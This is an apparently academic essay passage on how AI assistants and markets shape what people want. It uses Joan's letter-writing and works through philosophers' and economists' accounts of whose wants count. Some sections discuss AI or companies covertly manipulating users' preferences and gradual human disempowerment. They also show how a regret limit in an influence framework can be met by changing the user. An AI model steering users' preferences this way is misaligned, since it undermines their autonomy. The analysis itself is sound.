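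He could avoid this by predicting what he will do and not logging on, or by installing an app that cuts him off after five minutes. Most people would approve, because they think what he wants at one o'clock should count for more than a craving that lasts half an hour. Joan's change has lasted two years and may be permanent, so it is harder to dismiss as a temptation.

### What she used to want

One advantage of going by Joan's earlier wants is that the assistant had no part in shaping them. They also have some claim to count if prudence concerns a whole life. *Prudence* (Bricker, 1980) describes a prudent person as one who best coordinates and satisfies her past, present and future desires. If the assistant goes by Joan's earlier wants, it should encourage her to write the letter herself.

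People can be right to give up a want. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band but has lost all interest and now wants to study physics. On the day a university offers her a place, some friends ask her to join their new band. Hardly anyone would say she owes it to her younger self to accept the friends' offer.

The same goes for whole societies. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagined Americans in 1800 seeing the country as it was in 2000, and wrote that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

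Technology shapes people's earlier wants too. Joan's love of letters depended on cheap paper and a reliable postal service. Her earlier wants are useful for judging the assistant, but they can't show whether she has outgrown her old view of letters or lost something.

### What she will want later

In a year, Joan will know more about what it is like to live with the assistant, so perhaps it should do whatever she will then be glad it did.

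In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul showed why this is difficult. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned in advance and also change what they care about most. Her best-known example is having a child. Pettigrew struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt. He valued time with his friends, but had watched other people become parents and come to value time with their child more. If he adopted, he would probably approve of the decision, but by values he did not yet hold. Paul suggested that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

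Being glad of a choice afterwards can be a bad reason to make it, even when the gladness is predictable and sincere. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, there is no risk. She clearly ought to wait, even though she would love a child conceived now and would not swap it for any other.

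A person's later wants can also count against whichever option she chooses. Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise those standards, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had written it.

Joan has the opposite problem. She will probably be glad next year whether the assistant keeps writing her letters or coaxes her back to writing until she is fluent again. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this worry about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. As Pettigrew explains, people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Of the wants Joan might go by, her later ones are those the assistant can influence most.

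### Giving every self a share

Pettigrew would count all of them. He suggests that a person should treat herself as a group made up of her selves at different times, who have different values. She would rely on her present beliefs about the world, but take a weighted average of how much her past, present and future selves value each outcome. If Joan once believed that her sister could spot a machine-written letter at a glance, and now knows better, she would ignore the old belief but still count the values she held then.

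For an outcome *o*, the calculation is

U(*o*) = w₁ × past score + w₂ × present score + w₃ × future score

where the weights add up to 1. The future score comes from the self who would exist if *o* happened, so the two options bring in two different future Joans. With invented scores out of 10, it might look like this:

| Which Joan | Weight | Score if Joan writes | Score if the assistant writes |
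|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years ago | 0.25 | 9 | 2 |
| Now | 0.50 | 4 | 7 |
| In future, used to whichever she chose | 0.25 | 8 | 8 |
| Weighted average | | 6.25 | 6.00 |

Joan should write the letter, by a narrow margin. If past Joan's weight falls to 0.15 and present Joan's rises to 0.60, having the assistant write it scores higher, by 6.50 to 5.75. With these scores, the two future Joans cancel each other out, so the assistant option scores higher whenever present Joan has more than about 2.3 times the weight of past Joan.

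This method is attractive because no single self can dictate to the others. It also explains why both the old letter-writer and the contented user seem to have a point. But someone has to choose the weights, and Pettigrew spends the second half of his book on how to choose them. He also devotes a chapter to whether different selves' scores can be compared, which was also a problem with adding up Bob's scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that dividing a life into separate selves ignores the practical unity that makes someone one person.

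Weighting reduces technology's influence but doesn't remove it. Suppose the company makes its assistant so delightful that the future Joan who uses it would score it 10 instead of 8. Under the original weights, its average rises to 6.50 and it overtakes writing by hand. This happens only because she would come to like using the assistant more, even though the letters would be no better.

### How the want came about

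Perhaps how a want formed matters more than when the person had it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted, without his noticing, to what he can get. Elster used such cases to argue against judging a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, since people who have stopped wanting what they cannot have would count as satisfied. He contrasted the fox with someone who deliberately trains herself to be content with what is possible.

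The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum made similar points about poverty and the position of women. Sen cites a survey taken near Calcutta the year after the 1943 Bengal famine, in which widows complained of poor health far less often than widowers, though widows were generally more deprived. The widows may have complained less because they had learned to expect little.

Joan's situation differed from the fox's when she started, because she could still write for herself. But like the planner who stopped writing minutes by hand, she may now find writing tedious partly because she is out of practice. To that extent, her contentment would resemble the fox's.

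Donald Bruckner replied in "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009) that adapting to one's options is often rational. A man who is too old to play professional football does well to become interested in coaching. Bruckner argued that whether an adapted preference is worth pursuing depends on the person's own appraisal of it.

Franklin and colleagues look at how a want was formed, distinguishing permissible changes of preference from manipulation. They argue that people have "preference-change preferences", or preferences about how their wants come about. They draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that hidden influence undermines autonomy because the person cannot correctly understand why she wants what she does. On this view, manipulation and induced addiction undermine autonomy, but learning and deliberately shaping one's own character do not.

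What the assistant should do for Joan then depends on how she came to want its help. If she compared its letters with her own and preferred its version, it should write the birthday letter. If the company secretly tuned the app to make her own sentences look clumsy, her current want carries little weight, and the company should remove the feature and let her try both ways again. One strength of this test is that an investigator could check the software without relying on Joan's approval of it.

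But people fail to notice most of what shapes them. Joan may never have realised that she came to love letters because her mother praised her thank-you notes. A strict rule against unnoticed influence would disqualify her old want along with her new one. Opinions about which influences are acceptable can change too. Someone whose software has finished her sentences for years may see nothing wrong with it. If her preference-change preferences determine which influences are acceptable, technology can therefore affect which ones qualify.

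### What she wants to want

In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict craves a drug and also wants not to crave it. Frankfurt thought that the ability to favor some of one's desires over others was central to being a person. The best argument for giving second-order desires authority is that they let a person change without betraying herself. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness in everything and cannot see the point of joking, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. If he spends time with a funny friend and his tastes shift, he has changed in a way he wanted to.

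Someone asks Joan whether she likes being a person who doesn't fuss over letters. She says she does, and that she used to be rather precious about them. Because she endorses her current attitude on reflection, the assistant should write the letter.

The main objection is that second-order desires often change together with the desires they are about. Ten years ago, Joan would have been just as pleased to be someone who took trouble over letters. Pettigrew concludes that appealing to higher-order preferences "merely pushes the problem back a step", because Joan now has to decide which second-order desires to use. It is also unclear why a second-order desire should prevail when it conflicts with a first-order one. A person who craves sweets and wishes she didn't could end the conflict by giving up the wish. Franklin and colleagues, who consider meta-preferences essential, accept that a weak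 one should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

Joan's answer would be more informative if she said that she is happy to let the assistant write but wishes she weren't. That wish would have survived two years of influence against it, and it would be a good reason for the assistant to suggest that she write this letter herself.

### What she would want if she knew more

Some of Joan's wants may rest on mistakes. Suppose her sister keeps the old handwritten letters in a box and only skims the new ones. If Joan knew this, she might well want to write the birthday letter herself.

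In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it contains one, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. This is the best argument for going by informed wants, because doing so corrects people's mistakes by their own standards. It can also correct errors that technology has caused, such as a belief that nobody can tell the difference between the letters.

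But information cannot settle every case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish between preference changes that come from learning or reasoning and genuine changes of value, which can come from drift, a deliberate decision or a transformative experience. A person's new preferences are better informed than her old ones after learning but not after a change of value, when the facts give no reason to prefer either set. Even if the younger Joan and the present one both knew about the box, they might disagree about whether pleasing her sister is worth an afternoon's work.

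Yudkowsky went much further than correcting facts. He wanted a goal that programmers could give to a superintelligent AI without imposing their own morality on everyone else. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have the AI work out what humanity would wish for under several conditions:

- People *knew more*, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They *thought faster*, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better.
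- They *were more the people they wished they were*. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI should not count the killing as something Fred wants.
- They *had grown up farther together*, so that they had argued with and learned from one another instead of each reflecting alone.

The AI would act where the resulting wishes agreed, and leave options open where they conflicted or were unpredictable. People's wishes would also determine which of their desires counted and how the AI interpreted them. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point that humanity's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or abolish.

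He was wary of anyone doing the same thing on a small scale. He calls an extrapolation short-distance if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, and long-distance if she would find it incomprehensible. A human helper should usually act only on short-distance extrapolations, because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of running other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him. An assistant that followed this advice would tell Joan about the box and then do as she asked.

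### Choosing an ideal self

Even the ambitious version depends on the definition it starts from. Yudkowsky acknowledged that there might be several reasonable ways to define what people would want, each leading to wants that support keeping that definition. If several of the resulting worlds were good to live in, he was willing to accept any of them.

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that idealising a person's values means creating a finished set out of a muddled one, rather than using more information to uncover a set that already exists. Different ways of idealising therefore create different sets. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He calls the book brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards he would say that it had opened his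 eyes. It is unclear whether becoming fully informed includes reading it.

Joan's case could go the same way. She might decide after a month with her grandmother's letters that writing is one of the best things a person can do for a friend, or after a month with a better assistant that it was always a chore. If she does both, her final view may depend on the order.

Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the right process. The first is to find a process that is best regardless of the person's attitudes, and full information is the most promising candidate. But a being who knew everything would be so unlike Joan that she might have no reason to trust its tastes, and it would still have to decide how to weigh her conflicting desires. The second is to use the process she favours now. But she may be undecided between several, and this method assumes she can't be wrong about which one to trust.

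The third option is to use the process that Joan's idealised self would favour, which is circular, because she needs a process to find out who that self is. Looking for a process that approves of itself doesn't help either, because, as Carlsmith argues, self-approval is too easy to achieve. If someone brainwashed Joan into caring only about paperclips, she might afterwards call the brainwashing enlightenment.

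One reply is that the processes may mostly lead to the same wants. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, and hardly any version of Joan would want the birthday letter to insult her sister. Another reply, from a reader of the essay, is to idealise in small steps, with the person at each stage approving the next step. Carlsmith thought this reasonable as a working method, but the reader admitted that even the simplest steps involve value judgements.

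Carlsmith concludes that a person can treat her possible selves as advisers but has to decide for herself which to listen to. Joan would make that decision with the values she has now, much as Neurath's sailors have to stand on one part of the ship while they repair another. The assistant has helped to shape those values, so it influences whose advice she trusts as well as what she wants.

### Leaving wants out of it

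One alternative is to set aside Joan's wants and look at how her life is going. A researcher could find out whether she is lonely, whether she and her sister are still close, and how well she can write without help. Nussbaum developed a standard of this kind, a list of central capabilities, or things everyone should be able to do or be, such as living in good health, using their imagination and having close relationships. Except in special cases such as childhood, she asks only that people be able to do these things and leaves the choice to them. By this standard, the assistant may write the birthday letter as long as Joan could still write one herself and the sisters' friendship is not suffering.

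The best argument for such measures is that the assistant cannot do well on them merely by making Joan content, because being happy with its letters will not raise her mark on a writing test. Of all these standards, they come closest to escaping the loop.

One objection is that somebody else has to decide what goes on the list. Joan may answer that it is her life and she doesn't care how well she writes. A list that leaves out people's wants can also depend a good deal on their tools. Nussbaum includes literacy, which nobody could have listed before people invented writing. A list drawn up in 50 years might omit the ability to compose a letter, just as few people today would include reciting an epic from memory.

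This kind of measure can still help to decide how far to trust Joan's stated wants. If she can write a good letter in an hour but would rather not, she is choosing between two options open to her. If she sits down to write to her sister and finds that she no longer can, she may be content with the assistant only because she has lost the alternative.

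## Can markets and votes decide what to automate when wants are being shaped?

Many economists would say that Joan shows what she wants by paying for her assistant every month, since she would cancel if the letters were worth less to her than the fee. On this view, companies can learn what to automate next from millions of decisions like hers, and nobody has to list the capabilities people want or decide whether Joan's earlier or later wants should count.

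Payments also carry information that surveys lack. A worker who buys AI software to handle her invoices gives up whatever else the money would have bought, while she can tell a researcher that she would love AI to handle them without giving up anything.

The first welfare theorem in economics supports relying on markets. It describes an economy in which nobody is big enough to influence prices, everyone buys what they like best of what they can afford, and supply matches demand. Under some further conditions, the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could become better off without someone else becoming worse off.

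The proof starts from the opposite assumption, that some other arrangement would suit one person better and nobody worse. The goods that person would get must cost more than the ones she bought, or she would have bought them already. Everyone else's new goods must cost at least as much as their current ones, because anyone who could get something just as good for less would have done so and spent the savings. The new arrangement therefore costs more in total. But profit-seeking companies already produce the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the economy cannot supply the new goods.

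The theorem doesn't show that the outcome is fair, and it fails if people affect one another in ways that no price reflects. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, points out that the theorem also assumes people's preferences come from outside the economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.) The proof uses each person's preferences twice, to explain what she bought and to judge whether something else would be better for her. If her purchases have changed her preferences, "better" could mean better by her old preferences or by her new ones, and the proof doesn't settle which to use.

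### How a product can raise its own score

Suppose a company rents out bed-making robots. A family that is used to changing its sheets weekly would pay up to $10 a month to have fresh ones every day, and the robot rents for $8 a month. A year later, the family enjoys fresh sheets no more than it did at first, but it now dislikes sheets that aren't fresh so much that it would pay another $25 a month to avoid them. The company raises the rent to $30.

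| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure of daily sheets | $10 | $10 |
| Discomfort of going back to weekly sheets | $0 | $25 |
| Most the family would pay | $10 | $35 |
| Rent | $8 | $30 |
| Gain compared with returning the robot | $2 | $5 |
| Gain compared with never having rented it | $2 | −$20 |

The fifth row shows consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the price. By that measure, the robot now does the family more than twice as much good, although apart from the rent, the only change is that life without it has become worse. The last row shows the loss, which would not appear in sales figures. Calculating it also requires assuming that a dollar's worth of comfort means the same to the family before and after, and the same difficulty arises in adding up the scores of the two Bobs.

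### Markets and character

Galbraith and Hayek argued about people's wants for particular goods. The economist Samuel Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, asked how markets and other economic institutions affect people's values and habits in general. He identified five ways:

- People choose differently among the same options depending on whether the situation looks like a market.
- Rewards such as pay can change how much people want to do something for its own sake.
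- Markets affect who deals with whom and for how long, and so whether a reputation for honesty pays.
- The tasks people do affect their abilities and their values.
- Economic life changes how children learn values, for example by moving their education from the family to schools.

The fourth bears most directly on automation. Bowles cites experiments from the 1960s in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks. In under four hours, and without mentioning family or way of life, they changed people's attitudes on subjects ranging from how to organise a work group to the individual's place in society. If tasks have such effects, then people who decide which tasks to automate are also deciding which tasks will go on shaping them, and prices don't reflect this.

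The work other people do may also shape what a person values. The anthropologist Robert Edgerton found that herders valued independence more than farmers did, but that farmers in mainly herding tribes valued it almost twice as much as farmers in mainly farming tribes. A study that compared only individuals within one tribe could miss such an effect.

Bowles admitted that little of the evidence for his five effects would convince a confirmed sceptic, and that nobody knew how long values outlast the conditions that produced them. His only objection to taking preferences as given was that the assumption is unrealistic. He thought economists had respectable reasons for making it: it gives them a common framework, discourages governments from trying to re-engineer people's minds, and stops researchers from explaining every puzzle by a change of taste. Even Becker, who had defended the assumption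 of fixed tastes with Stigler, complained in a 1995 magazine column that the American welfare system corrupted the values passed on to children.

Bowles argues that changing preferences can produce a kind of market failure, because one person's preferences affect others in ways that no contract covers. For example, a woman's neighbours benefit from her habit of keeping promises and suffer from her taste for cigarettes. How people acquire their preferences is therefore partly a public matter, as schooling is. This isn't an argument for replacing markets with government, since governments, families and schools also shape people.

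### Quitting alone and quitting together

Purchases can be a misleading guide to what people want even when their wants haven't changed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* with American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. The experiments on Facebook had asked people how much they would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else kept using it. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked students what it would be worth to them if everyone gave up TikTok or Instagram together.

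The students made a series of choices between money and keeping their accounts for four weeks, which narrowed each person's price to a $20 range. In the first round, only the student would quit. In the second, the researchers would also have asked all the other participating students at the university to quit in return for payment. In the third, the student chose for everyone taking part, and could give up money to make them all quit. The researchers promised to pay the others just enough to compensate them, so that students would not have to worry about harming them.

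| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment they wanted if the others had been asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Users who chose for everyone to quit, with no payment | 60% | 46% |

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a trap. Many students use TikTok because everyone else does, and would prefer that nobody did. The arithmetic is the same as for the robot. The average user wants $55 to quit alone but would pay $24 to have everyone quit, including themselves, so being off TikTok must be about $79 worse when everyone else is still on it. A company can therefore raise demand for its product by making things worse for people who don't have it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, so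 that owning another phone can be embarrassing.

The students' explanations fit this account. Among users who would rather live in a world without Instagram, 76% mentioned a fear of missing out when asked why they still used it. For TikTok, 40% mentioned this fear and 33% mentioned addiction.

The results are a less reliable measure of what students in general want. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to take part. The mass deactivation depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university. That never happened, so nobody found out whether students would have been happy with it. As a check, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which people can give up without feeling excluded. Users still valued having maps when the choice covered everyone, so the method does not automatically make products look bad. But the value users placed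 on maps also fell significantly between the first round and the third, so part of the fall for TikTok and Instagram may reflect a general dislike of phones or large technology companies.

Even so, the experiment shows that a purchase reveals less about what people want than economists often assume. It shows that the buyer wants a product given that other people have it, but not whether she is glad that it exists. Similarly, an office worker may pay for an AI assistant because her colleagues' reports have become twice as long, without being glad that such assistants exist.

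### When companies and governments need people less

If purchases don't accurately reflect what people want, better measurement might help. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that measurement would not solve, in which companies and governments know what people want but have less and less reason to provide it.

People influence the economy and the state partly on purpose, by shopping, striking and voting. Kulveit and colleagues think being needed gives people even more influence. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies need workers, who then have money to spend on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law without being forced to. If AI takes over most of this work, people will have less money to spend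 and less power to pressure companies and governments by refusing to cooperate. A government funded by taxes from AI companies can more easily ignore its voters.

Culture has similarly depended on people to spread ideas and customs, and a custom that badly harmed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now produce songs, stories and conversation, and may increasingly pass ideas to one another. People slowly learned to resist spam, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to find ways of exploiting people's weaknesses faster than people can learn to resist.

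In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues concede that culture is harder to analyse than the economy, because it shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. This is a serious difficulty for their argument, because they call a society aligned to the extent that it satisfies what people want. A culture that taught people to want whatever AI supplied would therefore count as highly aligned. They reply that we can still judge how a culture affects people's welfare, but that requires a measure of welfare other than whether people get what they want.

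*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed most of their workers, people would keep much of their influence. This objection casts more doubt on how far the process will go than on whether it could begin. Pensioners may be another counterexample, because they do little paid work but politicians still court their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work. Nobody has observed a country that doesn't depend on human work, so their argument rests on plausible mechanisms rather than measurements.

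A government could protect people's spending power by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. One argument for this is the second welfare theorem, which holds that, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and leaving the rest to markets. But *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a companion to Perrier's paper of the same name, notes that the theorem needs a stable standard of welfare, while advanced AI may change people's preferences through persuasion or manipulation. People might then spend their income on things that sellers had led them to want.

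### Pricing influence, or measuring something else

Perrier tries to repair the first theorem by adding the missing conditions. One is that nobody can manipulate another person's beliefs or preferences without paying for it or being subject to rules about it. If an AI company breaks this condition, its customers may pay low prices and still be worse off. The theorem then no longer guarantees an efficient outcome, although one could still occur by luck.

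One of Perrier's remedies is to charge the company for its effect on the person's welfare, much as governments tax pollution. A regulator can measure the harm soot does to people's lungs by a standard of health that the factory doesn't influence. But to set a charge for changing a family's taste in sheets, the regulator would have to know how much worse off the family is, and that depends on whether the regulator judges by the family's old taste or its new one.

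Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, proposes judging technology mainly by people's capabilities, meaning what they can do and be, instead of by how well their wants are satisfied. On this view, the value of an AI system is the lasting difference it makes to those capabilities, compared with what would have happened without it. The more a system can shape preferences, the more independent evidence of well-being its owners should have to provide. Large gains in convenience could not make up for the loss of basic health or of the freedom to refuse.

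Ruan imagines two firms that install the same AI, halve the hours of work needed per unit of output and earn the same extra profit. One dismisses staff quickly and monitors the rest more closely. The other phases in the change, shares the profits and shortens the working week. The two firms would score about equally on productivity and profit, but not on a measure of capabilities.

As with Nussbaum's capabilities, somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and the choice could be contentious. Ruan's list includes spiritual and planetary well-being, and Ruan also counts a "collective expansion of consciousness" as a form of value, which many people would reject. Ruan answers that counting satisfied wants is not neutral either, because it favours people with money and whoever shaped the wants. An open list at least lets people argue about it. Ruan wants democratic procedures, independent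 measurement and protection for minorities, rather than leaving the list to AI developers alone, but accepts that governments, companies, experts or majorities could still capture the process. The proposal has not been tried, and it leaves the hardest decisions to politics.

### Votes and assemblies

Voting lets people choose to give up a product together, which they can't do as individual buyers. A student who quits TikTok alone is left out if the others stay. Judging by their choices in the experiment, 60% of TikTok users would have voted to suspend it. But a vote can go against what people want on average, because it counts strong and weak preferences equally. Instagram users would pay an average of $6 for everyone to quit, yet 54% chose to keep it. A ban would also need enforcing, since students still wanted to be paid $39 to give up TikTok when the others had been asked to quit too.

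People also bring the same wants to the polls that they bring to the shops. In the model of driverless buses, two towns with nearly the same opinions voted differently once, and each then grew fond of what it had. Even short-lived persuasion can matter in politics, because a vote may take place the next day, before the effect fades. Most of AI's effect on people's opinions of UK policies had faded after ten months.

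A citizens' assembly might do better. Its organisers choose residents at random, and the members hear evidence, question experts and discuss the subject before making recommendations. The process can correct false beliefs and lets members hear from people harmed by a technology, such as drivers who lost their jobs. It also gives members time to discover that they all use something none of them likes.

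In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers ask people for their views before and after such discussions. A change in their answers may mean that they have learned something. It may also reflect the organisers' choice of experts and briefing, or the questions themselves, since people often form preferences while answering. To check the influence of the briefings, a town could run two assemblies with briefings from rival sources. If both reached the same view, the briefings probably did not decide it. But if every member had ridden driverless buses for ten years, both assemblies could share a taste that the buses had created. Inviting people from the town that kept its drivers would show the members how much their own view owed to an earlier vote, though not which town was right.

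### What markets can find out

An assembly can only discuss ideas that somebody has already had. Most new products would probably lose a vote, but a company needs only enough customers to stay in business. 1X could start taking orders for its home robot without convincing most households that they wanted one. If a few thousand buyers find a use for it that no official had thought of and no survey had found, others can copy them. This is the strongest reason to keep markets even when wants are changeable. Ruan accepts it and argues that markets will remain useful wherever knowledge is scattered and people want different things.

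Customers can also leave a product without persuading anyone else. If Joan grows tired of her assistant, she can cancel it while her friends keep theirs, whereas the losers of a vote on buses have to ride whatever the majority chose. Companies can even sell protection against each other's products. Most people in the phone experiment used the tool that limited their screen time, so there is some demand for this kind of help. But competition may equally reward the company with the most habit-forming app, and leaving is hard when friends or colleagues stay. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that regulators look for product features that leave non-users worse off, and that competition policy might sometimes aim for smaller networks.

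Variety also lets researchers see how each arrangement affects what people want. When some families rent robots, some own washing machines and some use a laundry, researchers can compare their wants. If a town automates every bus, no passengers still ride with a driver, so researchers lose their comparison group. The same problem arises when nearly everyone in a market takes advice from the same assistant.

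## What can designers and institutions do without a fixed target?

A company that sells an assistant to millions of people has to decide what the assistant should do when its advice may be changing the person who takes it, even though neither philosophers nor voters have settled whose wants count. Any rule that permits good changes and forbids bad ones needs a standard of good change. The assistant may have helped shape a standard that comes from the user, and users can fairly ask why they should accept one that comes from the company. Some precautions don't need such a standard, which makes them more valuable.

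### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran's Constructive Alignment is the most detailed proposal. They accept that AI will influence people's preferences and try to set limits on how it does so. Their model describes the situation at each time t by the state of the world (xₜ), the person's preferences (θₜ) and her beliefs about the world (bₜ). The AI's actions (aₜ) and the way designers have arranged the interaction (mₜ), such as which option appears first on the screen, then affect all three.

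Carroll and colleagues had combined beliefs and preferences in θ. Separating them lets the model distinguish a man who learns that cycling is safe from one who acquires a taste for it. The preferences also have layers, from passing wants to abstract values, so the model can represent someone whose habits conflict with her principles. But nobody can observe beliefs or preferences directly. The AI has to infer them from what people say and do, so it still needs assumptions about how people make mistakes.

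The AI tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole period, as best it can estimate it, but only in ways that meet five constraints:

| Constraint | What the AI has to avoid | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Too much conflict between a person's wants, goals and values | How to measure conflict, and how much to allow |
| Reflective endorsement | A course of events that she will reject afterwards | When to ask her, and how much regret to allow |
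| Bounded influence | Moving her preferences too far from where they would have been | The course to compare with, and the limits |
| Epistemic integrity | Making her more mistaken about facts that affect her wants | What evidence settles the facts |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Narrowing her future options while it is unsure what she wants | How to measure her options |

Reflective endorsement has the simplest formula. Let τ stand for everything that happens up to the final time T, and let D measure how strongly the person, looking back, would have preferred some readily available alternative. The constraint is

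D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where ε is the most regret the designers will accept. The person judges by θ_T, her preferences at the end, which the system has helped to form. A family that has come to love daily fresh sheets will report no regret, so its bed-making robot passes. Carroll and colleagues' final reward has the same weakness, though it does less harm here. An AI that maximises final approval always gains by making people more enthusiastic, whereas one that only has to keep regret below a limit gains nothing once it has done so. It can still get below the limit by changing the person.

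Bounded influence is meant to catch such cases. It compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy, π, with her expected preferences under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δₜ = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here d measures distance. The gap may never exceed a limit δ, and the sum of the gaps over the whole period may not exceed a budget B.

Suppose θ is the number of times a week the family wants fresh sheets, and that it would have stayed at one without the robot. With the robot, it rises to two, three, four and four over the four quarters of a year. The gaps are 1, 2, 3 and 3, which total 9, so the robot passes if δ is 3 and B is 10. In the next quarter the family still wants four changes a week, so the total reaches 12 and the robot fails, even though its influence has not grown. A fixed budget therefore limits how long an influence can last as well as how large it can be. A tutor whose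 pupil came to love geometry would also exceed the budget eventually if the pupil kept loving it.

Designers can avoid this by choosing another baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, who would also have changed the pupil. But choosing the baseline then involves judging which changes are good. If the robot's maker chose a household where a rival's robot changes the beds just as often, the gap might be zero. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is also wrong for someone whose present course involves addiction or violence.

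The formula has two further problems. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the total amount. A family that went from one change a week to four overnight could pass, while one that drifted to five over ten years would fail. The formula also compares averages, so an assistant equally likely to push a voter sharply left or sharply right could leave the average unchanged and count as having no influence.

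The other constraints help in some cases. Epistemic integrity protects Bob, because the conspiracy theories are false. It doesn't protect the family, which has no mistaken beliefs about sheets. An assistant can also achieve inner coherence in the wrong way. If Joan values writing her own letters but wants the ease of having them written for her, an assistant could reduce the conflict by helping her write or by gradually weakening that value. Kanwal and Tran prefer to bring practical goals back into line with deeper commitments, but their measure of conflict falls by the same amount either way.

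Kanwal and Tran present Constructive Alignment as a framework and report no experiments. They leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline open, and say that each choice involves moral commitments. They also propose that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a companion someone talks to every day would face stricter limits than a route planner. That is sensible, but a company would need to know how influential its product is before or soon after launch.

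### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should aim to meet the standards that suit its role, as people expect a tutor or a secretary to do, rather than treat a person's preferences as its target. An assistant would still have to learn what its user wants, but those standards would govern how it helps.

They argue that chatbot companies already do something like this without describing it that way. When a company pays people to compare two answers, it usually asks which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would enjoy more. The raters are judging how good an answer is of its kind, and their judgements are evidence about the standard the company is after.

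Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a general AI assistant on the ideal of a good human assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants, or apply her preferences from one part of her life to another without good reason. When she has to choose between options that are difficult to compare, it helps her understand them without pretending to know which is best. It respects the values behind her requests and considers other people's interests, so it might refuse to help her hurt someone.

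The main advantage of these norms here is that they concern the assistant's conduct more than the state the user ends up in. An inspector can find out whether a shopping assistant concealed a commission without deciding what its customers ought to like. Many of these norms are also older than AI, so AI did not produce them. People objected to flattering advisers and secretly paid agents long before chatbots existed.

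However, a good assistant also has to let a person's values change, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues require those changes to be "normatively acceptable". They accept changes that come from exploration, reflection, deliberate choice and even drift, and exclude manipulation, but they acknowledge that it is not obvious how to draw the line. They want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its norms, with different norms for different systems. That gives this standard of good preference change a legitimate source, but the negotiators may have lived with assistants for years, and the assistants may have shaped what they want. Technology also changes the roles that the norms are meant for. A company that sells artificial companions can borrow some rules from friendship and some from therapy, but neither set fits fully, because friends don't charge a subscription and therapists try to end the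 treatment.

### Targets that move

If norms change, a specification based on them will go out of date. Tomašev and colleagues have tested a way for assistants to keep up. Their model has assistants pull people towards their past values with strength α. They propose weakening this pull whenever the user falls behind E, the values that suit current conditions:

rate of change of α = −η · α · gap² + κ(α₀ − α)

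The gap is the distance between the user's values and E, α₀ is the normal strength of the assistant's pull, and η and κ set how fast the pull weakens and recovers. If η and κ are equal and the gap stays the same, the pull's strength, α, settles at α₀ / (1 + gap²). A gap of 1 halves the pull, and a gap of 2 cuts it to a fifth.

In a simulation where a user's circumstances changed sharply, an assistant that always pulled her strongly towards its record of her values kept her at values that no longer suited her. An adaptive assistant, which weakened its pull while she was changing, allowed her values to change. But it also had to update its record faster during that period, or it drew her back towards her old values once its pull strengthened again.

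Tomašev and colleagues then let people's values affect the norms around them. In this version, assistants that slow change in individuals' values also slow change in society. If norms follow public opinion as fast as people learn from experience, a society without assistants changes at half the pace that outside conditions would set. If everyone has an assistant whose pull on its user equals its own learning rate, the pace falls to a third.

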